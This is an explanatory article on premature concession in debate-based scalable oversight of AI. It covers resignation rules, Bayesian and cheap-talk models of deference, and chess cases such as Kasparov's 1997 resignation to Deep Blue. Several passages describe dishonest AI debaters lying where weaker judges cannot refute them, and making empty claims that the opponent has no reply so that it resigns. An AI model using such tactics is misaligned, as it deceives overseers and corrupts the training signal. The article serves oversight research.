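# Conceding too early to an AI presumed to be stronger in debate-based oversight

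## What it means to concede in a debate judged by a human

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which side won. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can check the work of systems more capable than themselves. One way it can fail is that a debater or judge concedes a point that would have held up, because the other side seems too strong to be worth resisting.

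*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the method its standard form. Two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. If that holds, a system that takes part in many debates learns that false answers lose.

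The debates serve mainly as training. Once training is over, a user can take the system's opening answer and skip the argument. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a debate run once, with no training behind it, gives no particular reason to think the winning answer is right. In some later versions, the size of the reward depends on the judge's confidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes one in which a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one.

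Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a simpler arrangement in which the judge hears from a single AI. Since there is no opponent, only the judge can concede to the AI. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy. Its consultant had to argue for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half, and the judge could question the consultant and chose when to stop. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a milder version, open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), everyday use of AI has much the same structure, in that a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

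### The resignation rule

In the debates Irving and colleagues describe, the exchange continues until one debater concludes that nothing more it could say would sway the judge, and resigns. Their example shows why the judge's feeling of certainty does not end the debate.

Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now favors Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which the judge had not known, so the judge favors Bali again. A judge who decided as soon as they felt confident would have chosen Bali after the opening statements, without considering the passport. One who decided after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska,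 without knowing about the expedited service.

Suppose, unlike in the original, that the judge has to leave in ten days. The expedited passport service takes two weeks, which is too long, so the passport objection holds and Alaska is the right answer. Suppose also that Alice thinks Bob is the better researcher. After the openings, she sees that the judge prefers Bali. She has the passport objection ready, but she assumes that Bob thought about passports before proposing Bali and must have a reply, so raising the objection would only delay her defeat. She resigns, and the judge books Bali. If she had continued, Bob would have brought up the expedited service, she would have pointed to the departure date, and he would have had no answer. Alice was right that Bob had a reply, but she never found out that it fails.

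The same can happen to Bob. If the trip is two months away, Bali is a good answer, but he gives it up by resigning when he hears the word "passport".

The scoring does not reward conceding, because a debater who resigns gives up any chance that one more statement would win. Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to act like a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but makes a win more likely. They think this could help, because the debater may find a subtle argument that turns out to matter, but could also be dangerous, because lying is another way to gamble. Debaters have a reason to resign only when they are penalized for continuing. Michael and colleagues gave judges a small penalty for each extra round but gave debaters none, so that a debater who expected to lose would have no reason to lose faster.

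An unsure debater can plead ignorance instead of resigning. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to rank them with confidence, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward such a plea only if it withstands the opponent's challenge, whereas a resignation faces no challenge.

### Switching, silence and agreement

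In the 2018 design, the clearest way to concede is to resign, but a debater can also lose by changing its answer. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. Bob wins, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments.

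The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" gives some support to holding debaters to their opening answers. Two programs argued over which digit appeared in a handwritten numeral, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels in all, the honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt the lie during the game. The experiment did not test resignation, since every game ran for a fixed number of turns.

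Silence can also be a concession. In another game from the same paper, two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and the debaters may lie about it, but each may reveal one actual pixel during the debate. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win immediately, so Irving and colleagues treat his choice not to reveal it as an admission that she is telling the truth. When OpenAI staff played the game informally, the honest player tended to win, according to *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the paper. The inference from silence is fairly safe here because Bob can check the photograph himself. It would be much weaker if checking Alice's claim took a week and Bob kept quiet because he assumed that she had done the work.

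By late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had made concession a formal move in their rules for people debating physics problems, which they set out in *Writeup*. Each debater makes a short argument, the opponent lists objections, and the debater concedes or challenges each one. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. If no challenges remain, the judge rules, and is instructed to assume that the conceded objections would more likely than not have succeeded in a debate. The judge may also treat as true any claim that both debaters accept.

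Under these rules, a judge treats a concession as direct evidence, and the team was fairly sure that this is the wrong inference to draw. A debater has reason to fight an objection only if fighting gives it a better chance of winning than conceding. A concession therefore reflects the debater's estimate of its odds of winning, which a judge cannot simply treat as an estimate of the truth.

### One path through the tree

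Judges rely on concessions because a short debate has to settle a question whose full justification is too large for anyone to read. Every statement has many possible replies, and each reply has many counter-replies. A debate follows one path through this tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best move depends on all the ways the game could continue, so a novice cannot evaluate a move by AlphaZero, a game-playing program far stronger than any human. But another copy of AlphaZero can supply the countermove, and the two copies can play until the game ends, when the novice need only compare the scores. A single game between strong players is evidence about the moves they did not play, because each player would have chosen a better move if it had found one.

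The logic is easiest to see in a debate of two statements. On a question q, Alice says x, Bob says y, and the verdict H(q, x, y) equals 1 if Alice wins. Alice has a winning case if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some statement x wins against every reply y. The judge sees one x and one y. The "every" comes from Bob, who has looked for the most damaging reply and found none that works. Longer debates stack more of these alternating layers. With optimal play on both sides, Irving and colleagues prove, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and possibly a vast amount of time. If Bob resigns without looking, the judge still treats the result as "no reply works", although nobody has tested that.

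A small calculation shows how much evidence this destroys. Suppose that Bob has a winning reply in half of all debates. He always resigns when he has none, and he also resigns with probability c when he has one. The chance that a resignation means there really was no winning reply is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5c) = 1 / (1 + c).

A resignation is proof if c is 0, and is right two times in three if c is 0.5. If c is 1, Bob gives up against this opponent whatever the position, so the judge is back at even odds and has learned nothing from the debate.

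Barnes and colleagues give an example in which the debate has to narrow to a small claim before the lie is easy to see. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater supports this by claiming that there are five primes up to 10, and supports that by claiming that two of them are above 5. Anyone can check the last claim by going through 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and finding only one prime, 7. If the honest debater concedes after the first exchange, the judge has no easy way to see what is wrong with the answer of nine. Barnes said in her interview with Filan that a win is evidence for an answer only "assuming that the opposing debater is actually playing reasonably" and raises the relevant criticisms.

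Early resignation can also hide a failing debate. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If that opinion still swings with each new statement at the end, the method is not working. When a debater resigns, there are no more statements to swing the judge's opinion, so the debate looks settled.

They assume that the debaters are "approximately matched in strength" for the same reason. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute, and his failure to answer her is then only weak evidence that she is right. They match the debaters by using the same trained network for both sides. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later designed protocols for less evenly matched debaters, in which the honest side can succeed with a polynomial number of computing steps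 even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

Both papers deal with how strong the debaters are. Whether a debater resigns depends on what it expects to happen next, and so on the opponent's presumed strength, which is how good the debater believes the opponent to be. Matching the debaters' abilities does not by itself match those beliefs.

### Who gives way, and when it is premature

A person who argues against an AI is the most obvious candidate for conceding too early. The 2018 design puts AI systems on both sides, but a specialist who disputes a model's answer is in Alice's position. The specialist usually knows that the model has read more and works faster, and may stop arguing for that reason.

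When two AIs debate, the designer can make them equally strong, and whether either concedes depends on its training and the rules. Many current protocols forbid conceding once the debate has begun. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines debate so that debaters keep their initial answers, "neither consultant can concede", and the debate always runs to its turn limit. Elasky and colleagues also bar debaters from changing position during a round, but their critic may agree with the proposed answer from the outset. The judge must then still rule, without hearing anyone argue against that answer.

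Jiang and colleagues also study a cooperative alternative in which either side may adopt the other's answer. They call it "overthinking" when a side switches from the right answer to the wrong one, and an "agreement trap" when both sides finish on the wrong answer. They assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both sides agree on, so in their model an agreement trap almost always leads to a wrong verdict.

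Even when debaters may not concede, the judge can still give in by ruling for one side without checking its case. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50-50 until they have fully satisfactory reasons for an answer, even when one debater has clearly argued better. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar line between judges who treat a critic's objection as a claim to verify and judges who treat it as "testimony to summarize". Stopping early is a related fault. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning. These judges were not necessarily deferring, in the sense of adopting an answer because of who gave it. Each extra round counted against them, and some may have been in a hurry.

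A concession is premature if it meets two conditions. First, the side that yielded could have won the point, or at least kept it open, with the arguments and evidence available to it. Second, it yielded because of a belief about its opponent, such as that the opponent had seen further ahead, and nobody had checked the point itself.

Alice's resignation with ten days to go meets both conditions, because she deferred to Bob without checking and gave up a point she could have held. If she had looked up the expedited service, misread two weeks as two days and then resigned, she would have made an ordinary mistake. If the trip had been two months away and she had resigned out of respect for Bob, she would still have deferred without checking, but she could not have held the point. This does not settle whether deferring like that is a sensible policy.

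The definition of conceding must also account for the judge. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by whether their conclusions fit what one already thinks. A debater with the truth on its side may correctly expect that nothing more it says will persuade a judge with this bias. Resigning then fully complies with the 2018 rule, but the debater resigns because of the judge's stubbornness rather than the opponent's strength.

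A transcript that ends with a concession doesn't show whether the point was defensible or why the debater yielded. Someone has to continue the dispute from where it stopped to find out whether the point could be defended. Researchers have to ask the debater why they yielded, or vary what the debater believes about the opponent while keeping the dispute the same.

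## When giving up to a stronger opponent is reasonable

Always resigning to stronger opponents can be a sensible policy, even though a debater who follows it will sometimes concede a point they could have defended. Chess players routinely resign games that look lost, usually without working out every line. Whether they are right to resign depends on how likely they are to save the game and how much time and effort it would take to play on.

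Let q be the chance that a saving reply exists and that the player will find it. Let V be the value of the result it would save, and c the cost of going on, in time, effort or penalties. Continuing is worthwhile when

qV > c.

Players rarely know q. They can estimate it from how often similar positions turn out to be defensible, then adjust for this opponent's choice to enter this position.

### What a strong move tells the other side

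The following numbers are only illustrative. A chess player sees that the opponent may be about to make a capture that looks decisive. From experience, the player thinks that 10% of such captures leave the defender a saving resource, meaning some hidden move that rescues the game. Then the opponent makes the capture. Assume that the opponent always plays a capture that is sound, and plays one that leaves a resource with probability a. The rest of the time, the opponent notices the resource and plays something else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a resource is there is now

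0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9).

If an opponent allows such resources only 5% of the time, the chance that one exists is about 0.55%. If a second opponent allows them half the time, the chance is about 5.3%. Assume V is 1, c is 0.01, and the player would certainly find any resource that exists. Playing on against the first opponent gains 0.0055 on average, which is less than c, so the player should resign. Against the second, it gains 0.053, about five times c, so the player should continue.

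The board is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on the player's estimate of the opponent's lookahead. With these numbers, the player breaks even against an opponent who allows one resource in eleven, or about 9%. The estimate doesn't have to be far off to cause a wrong decision. A player who puts the rate at 5% when it is 15% will resign games that are worth playing.

Assuming that the player would find every resource is generous. If the player would find only one in six, q falls below 1% even against the second opponent, and resigning is right again. A weaker player can therefore be right to resign where a stronger one should play on. But a player deciding whether to resign doesn't have to see the whole rescue yet, because a resource ten moves away will be only two moves away after eight more moves. In the vacation debate, Alice would have seen why Bob's reply failed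 as soon as he made it. People who estimate q from what they can see now will therefore tend to put it too low.

### Resources beyond the search horizon

Early chess programs show how even a strong opponent can miss so much. A program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a fixed formula. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, pointed out that whatever the formula cannot detect at that depth "does not exist as far as the program is concerned". He called the resulting errors the horizon effect, a term he had already used in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

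His simplest illustration is a position in which the two sides have equal material but one is about to capture the other's queen. A program that stops there and counts the pieces scores the position as level. Programmers try to avoid this error by searching unsettled positions further until they become quiet. Berliner argued that even with this remedy, a program with a maximum depth makes arbitrary errors. The best programs of the time looked about five plies (moves by one side) ahead, and he regularly let his own program go to ten.

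The effect can also make a blunder look profound. Suppose a program that searches six plies ahead finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Giving up a rook first delays that loss to the eighth ply, beyond its search, so the program gives up the rook and later loses the queen as well. A human opponent who assumes that the machine has searched further ahead may mistake the sacrifice for part of a deep plan.

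The decision to resign should therefore depend on how often the opponent misses the kind of resource that might exist here, which can be very different from how often it errs overall. A program will almost never allow a resource that lies well within its search. But if the resource lies beyond the search horizon and nothing in the position hints at it, the program has no reason to avoid the move. Then a is 1, the move is no evidence, and the chance stays at 10%. Garry Kasparov missed a deep draw when he resigned to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The Independent reported that the saving check came at the end of a long variation.

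The comparison with debate is loose because debaters do not search to a fixed depth. Still, an AI that has prepared a reply to an objection may not have considered how someone could rebut it.

### Moves are evidence, but claims may not be

An opponent's move is evidence because a bad one hurts the opponent. Moves bring losses or risks, or narrow a player's later choices, so they carry a different sort of evidence from speech. As the economist Thomas Schelling put it, "Talk can be cheap, when moves are not" (quoted in Streb and Torrens, *Meaningful Talk*, 2011). Irving and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they say that an amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, without being able to evaluate their moves.

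Now suppose that the opponent, instead of moving, says "You have no reply." The opponent would like the other side to resign whether or not a reply exists, and loses nothing by saying so. If the opponent would say it in either case, the likelihood ratio is

P(says it | a reply exists) / P(says it | no reply exists) = 1,

and the chance of a saving reply is 10% after the sentence, just as it was before. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal of this kind neutral, because it leaves every prior belief where it was. The opponent's strength makes no difference here. A grandmaster may know perfectly well whether a reply exists, but the sentence still doesn't pass that knowledge on.

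Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements a speaker can make without any direct loss. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use an example to explain when such talk is worth listening to. Sally wants a job at a company called Rayco, which has a demanding position suited to high ability and an undemanding one suited to low ability. Sally knows her ability, while Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. Rayco gains 1 by putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch.

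If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it always chooses the undemanding one. Sally therefore doesn't get the demanding job even when she is able and truthfully says so. A debater with a sound case is in the same position if it can only assert that the case is sound.

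Interests can also overlap in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed speaker then communicates only in coarse categories. Suppose that an answer's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, that the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high, and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the one it wants. The most the speaker can credibly convey is whether the quality is below or above 0.3. A listener who hears "below" estimates 0.15, and one who hears "above" estimates 0.65. A speaker whose answer's quality is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, midway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the speaker wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information.

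Debaters with a zero-sum reward are at the far end of this scale, since each one wants to win whatever the truth is. A judge should give no weight to a debater's assurance that the other side has no answer, but can give weight to arguments that someone can check, such as Bob's statement that expedited service takes two weeks.

Designers could make empty assurances more informative by penalizing false ones. Streb and Torrens discuss earlier work in which a penalty for misrepresentation turns cheap talk into a costly signal. In a debate, designers could, for example, deduct extra reward from a debater who says "you have no reply" when the opponent then produces one. But if the opponent believes the claim and resigns, nobody produces the reply and the false claim goes unpenalized.

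### When silence is an admission

*AI safety via debate* and later protocols let judges draw conclusions from what debaters do not say. A second group of economic models shows when this is safe. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication assume either that speakers can lie freely or that they can withhold information but cannot lie. Under the second assumption, silence can be very informative.

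*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the box unlabelled, but any label has to be true, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

Suppose that buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as average, with 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 will then label their boxes. Unlabelled boxes now hold 50 at most and about 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 start labelling too. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers also read "at least six apples" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Sellers end up disclosing everything even though no law requires it, which economists call unravelling.

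Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is unfavourable. This works only if communication is free and the buyer can tell that the salesman is holding something back.

In a debate, these conditions hold when a debater is known to have looked for a reply, could show one with little effort in a form the judge can verify, and would gain by showing it. If that debater stays silent, the judge can treat the silence as an admission that they have no reply, as in the photograph game.

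The argument also works against a debater that claims too much. If an AI says that its opponent has no reply, and could prove this in three lines, a judge should ask for the proof and count it against the AI if it doesn't provide one. This only works for short demonstrations. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years of medical training to explain. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can easily verify that. If an AI's full justification is that long, the judge learns little from the AI's failure to give it or from its assurance that it exists.

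Unravelling breaks down when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is informed. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) consider a firm that may or may not have news about a product it is developing. Managers announce good news and keep quiet about bad news. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so they can no longer assume the worst. A debater who resigns out of respect for a strong opponent creates the same problem for the judge.

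Short debates weaken the inference further. Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, so the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the weakest item reported. Similarly, a debater with room for three objections who leaves out a fourth has probably judged it no stronger than the other three, but the fourth objection may still be correct.

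People also don't always draw the inference when they should. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders in a simple disclosure game tended to reveal favourable information and withhold the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. This suggests that untrained judges may be too lenient with an AI that asserts a point it could easily have demonstrated, though the game involved no debate or AI.

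### Who pays for a wrong verdict

A chess player who resigns too early loses their own game. In oversight, the debater decides whether to continue, but a wrong verdict mostly harms the overseer, meaning whoever relies on it.

Against the careful opponent in the earlier example, there is a 0.55% chance that a saving reply exists. A debater who gains 1 by winning and loses 0.01 by continuing should therefore resign. Suppose that the overseer also loses 0.01 from another round, but loses 100 from a wrong verdict. The overseer should then want the debate to continue whenever the chance of a saving reply is above 0.01%, and here it is 55 times that. Because the resignation rule leaves the choice to the debater, the debate ends against the overseer's interests, even though the debater has made no mistake given its own incentives.

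Even if debaters aren't penalized for extra rounds, as in Michael and colleagues' work, c may be above 0. Human debaters have reasons to stop that the rules don't mention, such as tiredness or a reluctance to look foolish in front of a stronger party.

A wrong verdict during training also does more harm than a single lost game. It rewards a system for a false answer, and users may later accept that system's answers without any debate. Frequent resignation would also make resigning less justified. A strong opponent leaves few chances to recover partly because other players punish its mistakes. If they always resign to it, it earns the same reward for unsound arguments as for sound ones, so training doesn't discourage the unsound ones. The opponent might then become less careful while keeping its reputation, and debaters would resign based on an error rate that no longer held. Overseers who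 cannot continue every conceded debate could still audit a sample of resignations.

### The case for deferring

The player who resigns to the careful opponent is right about 180 times in 181. Playing out all 181 games would take effort worth 1.81 and save one game worth 1. Most concessions to a much stronger party are probably similar, and a protocol that banned them all would waste a lot of effort on cases that would be lost anyway.

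Judges have an even better reason to defer sometimes. Suppose a judge working alone gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, an expert gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the expert will be right on six out of seven of those. A judge who always sticks to their own opinion will still be right 60% of the time, while one who always defers will be right 90% of the time.

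If the judge investigates each disagreement instead of deferring, and settles it correctly 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises further, to about 94%. Each investigation then makes a correct answer on that question about nine percentage points more likely, and the judge should investigate when that improvement is worth more than the effort. If the judge's investigations are right fewer than six times in seven, deferring is better even when investigating takes no effort.

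Whether deference is reasonable also depends on what the stronger party wants. In another version of Farrell and Rabin's Rayco example, Sally wants whichever job suits her, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can in effect let her choose. Rayco expects to gain 2 by listening to her and 1.5 by ignoring her. Ignoring her also hurts Sally if she is able, because Rayco then puts her in a job that bores her.

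An AI that gives its own best answer resembles this Sally, and its record of being right is a good reason to accept what it says. A consultant assigned an answer to argue for is different, because the side it takes is no evidence that the answer is right, however capable the consultant is. When two equally strong AIs debate, the judge has as much reason to trust one as the other, so the judge cannot decide between them by deferring to AI in general.

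Deference is most reasonable when a person disagrees with a single capable model that is defending its own answer. Even then, the person has to assume that the model is trying to give the right answer, and supervisors use methods like debate partly because they cannot be sure of this.

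## Chess games resigned in positions that could have been saved

The best-documented case of an expert conceding too early to a machine is world chess champion Garry Kasparov's resignation against IBM's Deep Blue in New York on 4 May 1997. It was the second game of a six-game match, and Kasparov had won the first the day before. Within hours of his resignation, analysts had found a way for him to draw. Deep Blue, which examined roughly 200 million positions a second (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*), won the match 3½ to 2½.

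### The last position of game 2

Kasparov played Black and chose a closed, passive opening because computers had a reputation for handling such positions badly. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces anyway. By move 45 the two sides still had equal material, with a queen, a rook, a bishop and six pawns each, but Deep Blue's pieces were far more active. Deep Blue then moved its rook to a6 (45.Ra6), attacking Kasparov's queen.

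The obvious reply was to trade queens with 45...Qxc6 (the dots mark a move by Black). Kasparov saw that this loses, and he resigned. White would recapture with a pawn, leaving it two steps from becoming a queen, and Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, judged that Black would have to give up at least a piece to stop it.

That same day, someone posted a message titled "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!" to an internet newsgroup, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. With 45...Qe3, Black moves the queen deep into White's position and gives up a bishop. White takes it with 46.Qxd6, and Black answers 46...Re8, which saves the rook without giving check. Black is a bishop down but threatens to win one back. If White's bishop retreats with 47.Bf3, the black queen can check the white king indefinitely, which draws the game by perpetual check.

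White can try 47.h4 instead, which gives the king an extra square. Two chess columns gave different ways for Black to still draw. According to The Independent, taking White's bishop at once would lose, and Black had to reply 47...h5. Keene had Black take the bishop and make the same pawn move seven moves later.

During the third game, C.J. Tan, who led the IBM team, announced on stage that they had given 45...Qe3 to Deep Blue itself. After several minutes, the machine had evaluated it as a draw.

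Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue had allowed the draw because the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond its search horizon. It normally spent about three minutes on a move. When the team entered 45...Qe3 by hand, the search started closer to the end of the line and could follow it further. Playing on would have helped Kasparov in the same way, since he too would have been analysing from a later position.

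### Why Kasparov did not look

Within days of resigning, Kasparov said, "It played so brilliantly I didn't think to check it," as quoted in *Kasparov gets the blues in half-time draw* (Hartston, 1997). After the final game, he told reporters that he had expected such a strong machine to have ruled out perpetual check, according to *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997). If these accounts are accurate, he resigned because of what he believed about his opponent, without checking whether the position was lost.

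His belief came largely from an earlier move, 37.Be4. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) describes how programs of the time were known for grabbing material, and how Kasparov liked to offer them pawns in exchange for activity. Deep Blue declined the pawns and moved its bishop to stop Black's only counterplay. Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find such a move, and he suggested a human might have helped.

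Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue's search first favored going after the pawns, but its evaluation of that plan fell as it searched deeper. It spent about 15 minutes on the move, five times its usual allowance, and chose Be4. Everything it needed to find the move was within its search horizon. In *Deep Blue*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Corbit and others report that even a home-computer program released in 1996 found the move when a contributor let it run for an hour.

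Deep Blue's move Be4 was good evidence that it could judge that position, but Kasparov also took it as evidence that the machine had excluded a perpetual check many moves later, which it only weakly supported. Speelman (2025), in *Keeping the king upright*, writes that Kasparov "not unreasonably" believed the machine, while noting that computers in 1997 were much more prone to the horizon effect than they are now. Even so, trading queens was hopeless and resigning earned no points, so Kasparov had little to lose by spending a few more minutes on the alternatives.

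Other accounts put more weight on his state of mind. Schaeffer and Plaat think he resigned to avoid dragging out the humiliation. The game notes in The Independent's *Chess* column describe him as "too demoralised to spot" the draw. Khodarkovsky, who advised Kasparov during the match, and Shamkovich describe him in *A new era* as having no counterchances and simply waiting for the end, until he had "seen enough".

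Kasparov's book about the match, *Deep Thinking* (2017), also mentions his mood. In a passage quoted in the TalkChess thread, he says the moves of game 2 "left me with a lost position and crushed morale", and he apologizes to the Deep Blue team. There is less evidence that he was exhausted. He said after the match that a human needs a chance to rest and that he wanted any rematch to last at least 20 days, but game 2 took place on only the second day of play.

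Low morale and trust in the machine could easily have worked together. A dispirited player has less energy to search for a rescue, and he has a reason not to try if he believes the opponent has already ruled one out. He might have stopped early because he wanted to end a humiliating game, but he would presumably have taken the draw if he had seen it.

There is some reason to doubt Kasparov's claim that he trusted the machine. The claim fitted his argument after game 3 that a machine capable of Be4 could not have missed an "easy" draw, which supported his suspicion of human interference. On the other hand, a world champion gains little by admitting that he did not check. He later withdrew his conclusions about the game, in a 2016 interview mentioned in Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Trust in the machine is probably at least part of why he resigned, but nobody can tell whether he would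 have found 45...Qe3 against a human who had played the same moves.

Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine, to tell him he could have drawn Game 2. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he thought for five minutes and then accepted that he had missed the draw. He said later that he had never resigned a drawn position before. The mistake seems to have affected the rest of the match. "Game 2 had dramatic consequences, and I never recovered," he told reporters at the end.

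Kasparov resigned the sixth game after just 19 moves. The grandmaster and match commentator Yasser Seirawan called this premature too, and had expected him to fight on. But the alternative Seirawan analyses in *1997 Rematch* is also good for White. Another grandmaster, Patrick Wolff, told Weber that the resignation was "probably premature, but he was probably lost". Kasparov may therefore have resigned early in a game he could not have saved.

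### The rook move in game 1

A popular story traces Kasparov's awe to the day before. Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing and made an odd rook move, 44...Rd1. The game ended after Kasparov's next move. Supposedly, a bug produced the rook move, and Kasparov, who could not explain it, concluded that the machine had calculated extraordinarily far ahead. Kasparov has rejected this account.

Kasparov's statements and behavior in 1997 mostly support him. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he was exuberant after game 1 and that Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. At the end of the match, he said he had expected the computer to make certain kinds of mistakes, and that it had made them in game 1 but not afterwards. If the rook move had convinced him that the machine could see far ahead, he would probably have described game 1 differently. The story that he mistook a malfunction for foresight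 is therefore too doubtful to use as evidence.

### Whether game 2 was really drawn

Nobody has settled whether 45...Qe3 saves the game. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt recalled in the TalkChess thread that he and others had run all their computers overnight to convince people it was a draw. He remembered at least two programs scoring the position as drawn after searching for nearly 24 hours. Uri Blass, another contributor, replied that those programs had only counted the pieces as equal, and that White kept a positional advantage. He offered to play White by correspondence, though he was not certain he would win.

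The dispute resumed in 2017, when a forum member reported that *Deep Thinking* calls the final position lost. The main test of the draw is now a line in which White checks before Black can start checking: 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6 Qxe4 49.d6. White's last move attacks Black's rook with a pawn and opens a line for White's queen to attack Black's queen. Earlier analysis with the Rybka engine had considered 49...Qd3+ and found no perpetual check.

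In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL used the newer engine Stockfish 8 to find an improvement for Black, in which the queen gives check on b1 and then captures a pawn on f5 with another check. The engine scored the result as 0.00, or level. Another contributor explored alternatives for White and found no clear win, because White's king remained exposed. One participant still insisted that White wins in every line, but when someone tested an ending he had proposed, the engine again scored it as level.

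The published analysis therefore favours a draw without proving it, and the Chessprogramming wiki's "possibly drawn" is a fair description. Kasparov still resigned too early, because 45...Qe3 would at least have kept the result open. Deep Blue would then have had to find a win that strong engines were still failing to find 20 years later, and that its own evaluation said did not exist.

Some claims that a resigned position could have been saved turn out to be wrong. In New York in 1932, Reuben Fine resigned to Alexander Kevitz when both players were short of time. The *American Chess Bulletin* said that Fine had overlooked a rook move that draws, and the writer I.A. Horowitz still called the game an easy draw in 1947. But *Resignation in Chess*, Winter's collection of such cases, includes a reader's analysis showing that White wins against the rook move as well. Fine was probably right that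 he was lost, though perhaps only by luck. A dispute in an AI debate could be much harder to settle afterwards, since there may be no equivalent of a chess engine to consult.

### Giving in to a stronger human

Players also resign too early against people. In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, resigned a winning position in an online game against Magnus Carlsen, ranked first. It was the semifinal of the Chess.com Classic, each player had ten minutes for the whole game, and Carlsen needed only a draw to win the match.

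Carlsen had given up material for an attack and finished with 32...Bg4, a bishop move that attacked Nakamura's queen, rook and knight. Nakamura resigned within seconds, although he had about three minutes left. The Washington Times (2025) shows that Nakamura could have played 33.Rfg3, lining up both his rooks against Carlsen's king. If Carlsen takes the queen, Nakamura checkmates him immediately. Carlsen's best reply leaves Nakamura with a rook against a bishop and an extra pawn, which a player of Nakamura's ability should win.

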